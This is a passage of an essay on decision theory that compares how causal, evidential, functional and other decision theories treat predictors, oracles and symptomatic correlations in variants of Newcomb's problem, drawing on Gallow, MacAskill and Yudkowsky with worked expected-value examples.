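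In Gallow's simplest case, a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The oracle says that it will land tails. A version of CDT that uses only the coin's chances values the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50, or $25, and so recommends a bet that is sure to lose. Gallow attributes this to a mistaken account of supposition. If someone declines a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, we say that they would have won, not that they would have had an even chance of winning. The toss is causally independent of the bet, so the supposition should hold the result of the toss fixed. CDT then values the bet at −$50 and recommends declining it.

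Things are harder when the act affects what the oracle has foreseen. Suppose that an agent must flip one of two coins:

- The black coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads. Flipping it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails.
- The white coin has a two-thirds chance of landing tails. Flipping it wins and loses nothing.

The oracle says that the coin the agent flips will land tails. EDT values the black coin at −$90 and recommends the white one. On Gallow's account, an agent who flips the white coin has learned nothing about how the black one would have landed, and flipping the black one would have been worth $30 on average. If *c* is the agent's credence in flipping the black coin, CDT values it at:

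−90*c* + 30(1 − *c*) = 30 − 120*c*

CDT recommends the white coin when *c* is above a quarter and the black coin when it is below. Gallow admits that this instability is a problem for CDT, but it is the same problem that arises in Death in Damascus. He also thinks that CDT is right about what each act would achieve. The agent would be mistaken to think "It will land tails whatever I do", because the prophecy concerns only the coin that the agent actually flips.

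Foreknowledge can also create a correlation with the past. Suppose an agent and her sister each have a wrapped present, and one already contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent can put a sticker on either present, and the oracle says that the one with the sticker will contain the toy. According to EDT, she should put the sticker on her own present. Christopher Hitchcock's theory, which agrees with CDT when there is no foreknowledge, gives the same recommendation. Gallow's CDT ranks the two choices equally, because the sticker doesn't change what is inside. Gallow adds that if the sister valued the toy at $100 and paid $90 to put the sticker on her own present, an onlooker who could see inside both presents would think she had wasted her money.

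This repeats the better-informed adviser argument for two-boxing, so it will persuade only people who already accept that argument. On Gallow's CDT, the agent uses foreknowledge as evidence about facts she cannot influence, such as the toss in the first bet. She gives no weight to a correlation between her act and such a fact, whether the correlation comes from a predictor or an oracle.

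## Where does each proposal draw the line between a predictor and a symptom?

CDT ignores correlations between an act and things the act cannot influence, while EDT counts every such correlation that the agent's other knowledge does not screen off. The proposals in between have to distinguish predictors from causes like the smoking lesion, of which the act is only a symptom. We can find where each proposal draws this line by changing how the predictor works while keeping its accuracy fixed.

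### Five equally accurate cases

In each of these cases, 99% of people who take one box find the million, and 99% of those who take both do not. The agent knows what determined whether the million is there and cannot affect it now.

- An exact simulation: yesterday the predictor scanned the agent's brain and ran a simulation of her facing the boxes. An assistant misreads 1% of the results.
- A rough model: the predictor interviewed her, noted which arguments she finds convincing and worked out where they would lead her.
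- A questionnaire: last week she answered fifty questions, none of them about boxes, and the predictor compared her answers with those of past players. She doesn't know how it scored them.
- Nationality: equal numbers of Scottish and English people have played, and 99% of the Scots took one box while 99% of the English took both. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for every Scot and two-boxing for every English person. The agent knows this rule and her own nationality.
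- A soda: nobody makes a forecast. A drink that sways her choice also determines whether she gets the million.

The nationality case develops an example from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last case adapts what Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's soda. Researchers in a clinical trial randomly give half the participants one soda and half another. The first soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream and the second a strong desire for vanilla, but nobody can detect either desire by introspection. Each participant then chooses one of the two flavors. Those who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000 whatever they eat, and those who eat vanilla will receive $1,000 whatever they drank. Choosing chocolate therefore corresponds to taking one box, and choosing vanilla to taking both.

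In Yudkowsky's version, 90% of the people who chose each ice cream had drunk the matching soda. Under EDT, chocolate has an expected value of $900,000 and vanilla $101,000. But an EDT agent who could commit to a flavour before drinking would choose vanilla, because such an early commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. Yudkowsky counts this reversal against EDT, since the timing of her decision doesn't affect the payoffs.

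Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and the other took both. All four settled on vanilla, though one of the one-boxers first said chocolate. Nozick had suggested in 1993 that people weigh an act's evidential value against its causal value. That can't explain why three friends took one box but chose vanilla, because the sums and probabilities were the same in both problems. Four friends are a very small sample, but their answers show that taking one box and choosing vanilla appeals to some people who aren't committed to a theory.

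### What each theory recommends

A question mark shows where a theory leaves the answer open.

| | Exact simulation | Rough model | Questionnaire | Nationality | Soda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box: her choice is evidence of the result | One box: her choice is evidence of the forecast | One box: her choice is evidence of her score | Both: she already knows the forecast | Chocolate: her choice is evidence of the soda |
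| EDT with the tickle defence | One box: no feeling reveals the result | One box: she knows the arguments but not which will win | ? She may or may not notice the traits it measured | Both: she already knows the forecast | Chocolate: she has no urge to notice |
| CDT | Both: the simulation is over | Both: the forecast is over | Both: she cannot change her score | Both: she cannot change the forecast | Vanilla: she has already had the soda |
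| Spohn | One box: her earlier decision causes the result | One box: her earlier decision shows in the interview | ? Her answers may or may not come from the decision | Both: nationality lies behind the decision | Vanilla: the soda lies behind the decision |
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | One box: the simulation computes her procedure | One box: the model represents her procedure | ? The theory doesn't say how much modelling is enough | Both: the rule does not model her procedure | Vanilla: the soda does not model her procedure |
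| Kment, if she is certain that the past and the laws fix her act | One box: if she can take one, the result probably matches | One box: if she can take one, the forecast probably matches | One box: if she can take one, her score probably matches | Both: she already knows the forecast | Chocolate: if she can eat it, she probably had the chocolate soda |

On Kment's theory, an agent who is certain that the past and the laws leave her act open would take both boxes in all four box cases and choose vanilla. Where Spohn recommends taking only one box, he assumes that the agent had already decided when the predictor examined her.

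EDT's verdict on nationality depends on what the agent knows, as it did with the predictor who asked whether people studied philosophy. If she knew that the forecast was based on nationality, but not which nationality tends to one-box, her choice would be evidence about how her compatriots choose, and EDT would recommend taking one box.

As with the blackmail letter, what CDT recommends in the exact-simulation case can change if the agent might be the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box raises the real person's chance of getting the million from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. Under CDT, an agent who cares about the real person's winnings should therefore take one box if her credence that she is the simulation is above about one in a thousand. A commenter on MacAskill's post notes that an agent who cared only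 about herself would have no reason to do so, because a simulated agent gains nothing either way.

MacAskill objects to FDT's verdict on nationality. Most ways of predicting people do not involve running or representing their decision procedure. A predictor might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and expect her to struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT then recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory. MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that FDT's defenders could accept this. Demski is a co-author of *Embedded Agency*. MacAskill answers that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

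Several commenters think that taking both boxes is plainly right in the nationality case, and they have a good argument, because a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and a Scot who takes one gets $1,000,000. But one-boxers as a group are much richer than two-boxers here too, as they are in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who supports one-boxing mainly by its results therefore needs a reason to compare Scots only with other Scots, but not to compare people only with others whose boxes had the same contents. Under EDT, the reason is that the agent knows her nationality but not what is in the box. Under FDT, it is that the forecast depends on her procedure in Newcomb's problem but not in the nationality case.

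### Does the recommendation change too abruptly?

MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a mere statistical regularity. He imagines a physical state S, similar to the lesion, that makes people likely to one-box and also causes the million to be in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes here. Now suppose S leads to the million through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make someone one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill takes FDT to recommend taking one box in this case, and finds it arbitrary that adding another agent should change the recommendation. He also asks about agents who only partly understand what they are doing. If we made S gradually more like a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point switch FDT's recommendation.

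A commenter at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, argues that the detour doesn't matter, because S comes before the decision in both stories and does not depend on it. On this view, FDT should recommend taking both boxes in both stories. That is right if the other agent only recognises S, as someone might read the label on a soda bottle. But if the other agent works out how S will affect the decision-maker's reasoning and what she will conclude, the forecast may depend on her procedure as well as on S.

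Other replies point out that every decision theory has switching points. Someone choosing between two hotels will change their mind when one becomes slightly cheaper, but at that point the hotels are about equally good, so the choice hardly matters. If dependence on the agent's procedure were all or nothing, FDT would put two-boxing $1,000 ahead on one side of the line and one-boxing $979,000 ahead on the other. It is hard to believe that a tiny change in the predictor could make that much difference.

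The difficulty disappears if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model leaves the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". Let *d* be the amount by which the probability of the million rises if the agent's procedure outputs one-boxing instead of two-boxing. FDT then values one-boxing above two-boxing by 1,000,000*d* − 1,000:

| *d* | One-boxing minus two-boxing |
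|---|---|
| 0.98 | $979,000 |
| 0.1 | $99,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0 | −$1,000 |

The values now change smoothly, and the two acts are equally good at the switching point. But Yudkowsky and Soares give no general way to work out *d*, which measures how far the forecast would change with the output. *d* is different from the predictor's accuracy, which is the same in all five cases.

Demski's reply to MacAskill shows how a prediction based on nationality might depend weakly on the choice. Suppose that 10% of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and that it influences how they think about the boxes. If one of them chose differently, the others might too. Suppose also that 99% of Scots would take one box if the fairy-tale readers did, and 89% if they did not. A predictor who forecasts whatever most Scots do would forecast one-boxing in either case, so *d* would be 0. But a predictor who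 matches the group's rate, by forecasting one-boxing for a random 99% or 89% of Scots, would make *d* equal to 0.1, which is enough with these prizes for FDT to recommend one box.

The details of the case matter even when the predictor runs an exact simulation. In MacAskill's Bomb case, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left is free and Right costs $100. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she foresaw the agent taking Right, and she makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent sees a bomb in Left and a note in which the predictor says she foresaw Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death, because if the agent's decision procedure output Left, there would almost certainly be no bomb.

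A commenter replies that this depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the agent's response to seeing one did not influence the prediction, and she should take Right. If it saw a bomb, her response determined the prediction, and FDT recommends Left. Defenders accept the second verdict because, judged in advance, a policy of taking Left saves $100 at almost no risk. MacAskill answers that an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the one with the better outcome. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate over such recommendations as an impasse.

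### Would the correlation survive a change in the agent?

Another commenter on MacAskill's post distinguishes features that the agent can control through her choice from those she can't, such as nationality. Some defenders of FDT turn a similar idea into a test. They say the correlation should count if the forecasts would still match the agent's acts had she been running a different procedure.

The exact simulation passes because the predictor would have scanned and simulated the new procedure. The soda fails because the researchers would have assigned it at random regardless of her procedure. Nationality also fails, because a Scot with a two-boxing procedure is still a Scot, so the predictor would wrongly predict one-boxing. A predictor who relied on the agent's own earlier choices in the same game would pass if the agent's procedure changed before those choices.

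The questionnaire's result depends on how we imagine the change. Suppose that researchers could alter 1,000 one-boxers before they answered the questions:

- A broad change makes them less patient and less willing to keep promises, as well as making them take both boxes. Many of their answers change, and the forecast switches for, say, 400 of them. Then *d* is 0.4, and one-boxing is $399,000 better.
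- A narrow change makes them take both boxes in this game and leaves everything else about them alone. Their answers and forecasts stay the same. Then *d* is 0, and two-boxing is $1,000 better.

Either change would alter the simulation's prediction, but not the nationality rule's. In FDT, the agent considers what would happen if the procedure gave a different output for this particular input, which is closer to the narrow change. On that reading, the questionnaire is only a symptom, however accurate it is. But people who choose differently in real life usually differ in other ways too, and the questionnaire is accurate because of those differences. The test therefore can't classify the questionnaire until someone specifies which change to consider.

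Timing matters too, as it did when researchers assigned rules or acts at random. If they changed the agent after the predictor had filled the boxes, the agent's choice would no longer correlate even with the simulation. MacAskill recommends judging acts separately from kinds of person, because defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right kind of person to be. Similarly, the test may show that it is better to be a one-boxer when the predictor runs a simulation, without showing that an agent at the boxes should take only one.

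### Is there a fact about which computation a system performs?

FDT also assumes that there is a fact about whether a predictor computes the same function as the agent. MacAskill doubts that there always is. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator outputs the negative of each correct answer. If people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators do the same sums in different notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the calculators themselves determines which interpretation is correct. If he is right, whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor's output.

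One commenter answers that the notation doesn't matter. If the simulation gives its results in French, the agent can still pair "one box" with "une boîte" and "two boxes" with "deux boîtes", and compare what follows from each pair. The payoffs show which differences are relevant. For example, it matters which output leads the predictor to put in the million, but not how much power the simulation uses.

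This answers the calculator example, but MacAskill also raises a version of the objection that is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process performs many computations at once, depending on how we map its states to symbols. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and under FDT she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He adds that anyone who explains consciousness by computation also needs there to be facts about which computations a system performs.

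The survival test avoids the problem with the economy, because giving one agent a different procedure would not change the economy to match. It requires us to decide only what would have happened if the agent had been physically different, not which algorithm anything runs. But like updateless CDT, the test doesn't support cooperating with an identical program. If FDT's defenders use it to answer MacAskill's objection, they lose one of the main verdicts that set their theory apart.

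### When the agent knows only the track record

An agent who has seen many correct forecasts may have no idea how the predictor makes them. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, unless she gives enough credence to being in a simulation. EDT recommends taking one box as long as she knows nothing about herself that screens off her choice from the forecast. FDT requires her to have a credence in each way the predictor might work. A commenter on MacAskill's post suggests treating uncertainty between a lesion and a predictor in the same way, so that the agent switches from one act to the other as the probabilities change.

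Suppose she has the credences below and thinks the million has a 50% chance of being there when the forecast does not depend on her procedure. The figures for the questionnaire assume a weak dependence.

| How the predictor works | Credence | Million, if her procedure outputs one-boxing | Million, if it outputs two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It models her reasoning | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| It uses a questionnaire | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
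| It uses nationality or a hidden trait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weighting each row by its credence gives these probabilities of the million:

- One-boxing: 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.613
- Two-boxing: 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.387

One-boxing is therefore worth $613,000 and two-boxing $388,000. FDT recommends one-boxing, even though she thinks the predictor probably doesn't model her reasoning. If she considered only modelling and a hidden trait, a credence in modelling of just over one in a thousand would be enough for FDT to recommend it.

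The sizes of the prizes affect FDT's recommendation more than EDT's. If the transparent box held $300,000, FDT would value two-boxing at $687,000 and recommend taking both boxes. EDT would still recommend one-boxing, at $990,000 against $310,000, because it uses the predictor's 99% record regardless of how the predictor achieved it. An agent following Spohn could do a similar calculation using her credence that she had already decided when the predictor examined her.

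She can improve these credences if the record shows which people the predictor got right. A predictor that went by nationality would be wrong about every Scot who took both boxes. Suppose the record includes five such Scots and the predictor was right about all of them. She can then rule out nationality. A 99% accurate model of their reasoning would have had a 95% chance of getting all five right. She still can't rule out a hidden trait like the one in the soda case, which could have matched those five choices just as well.
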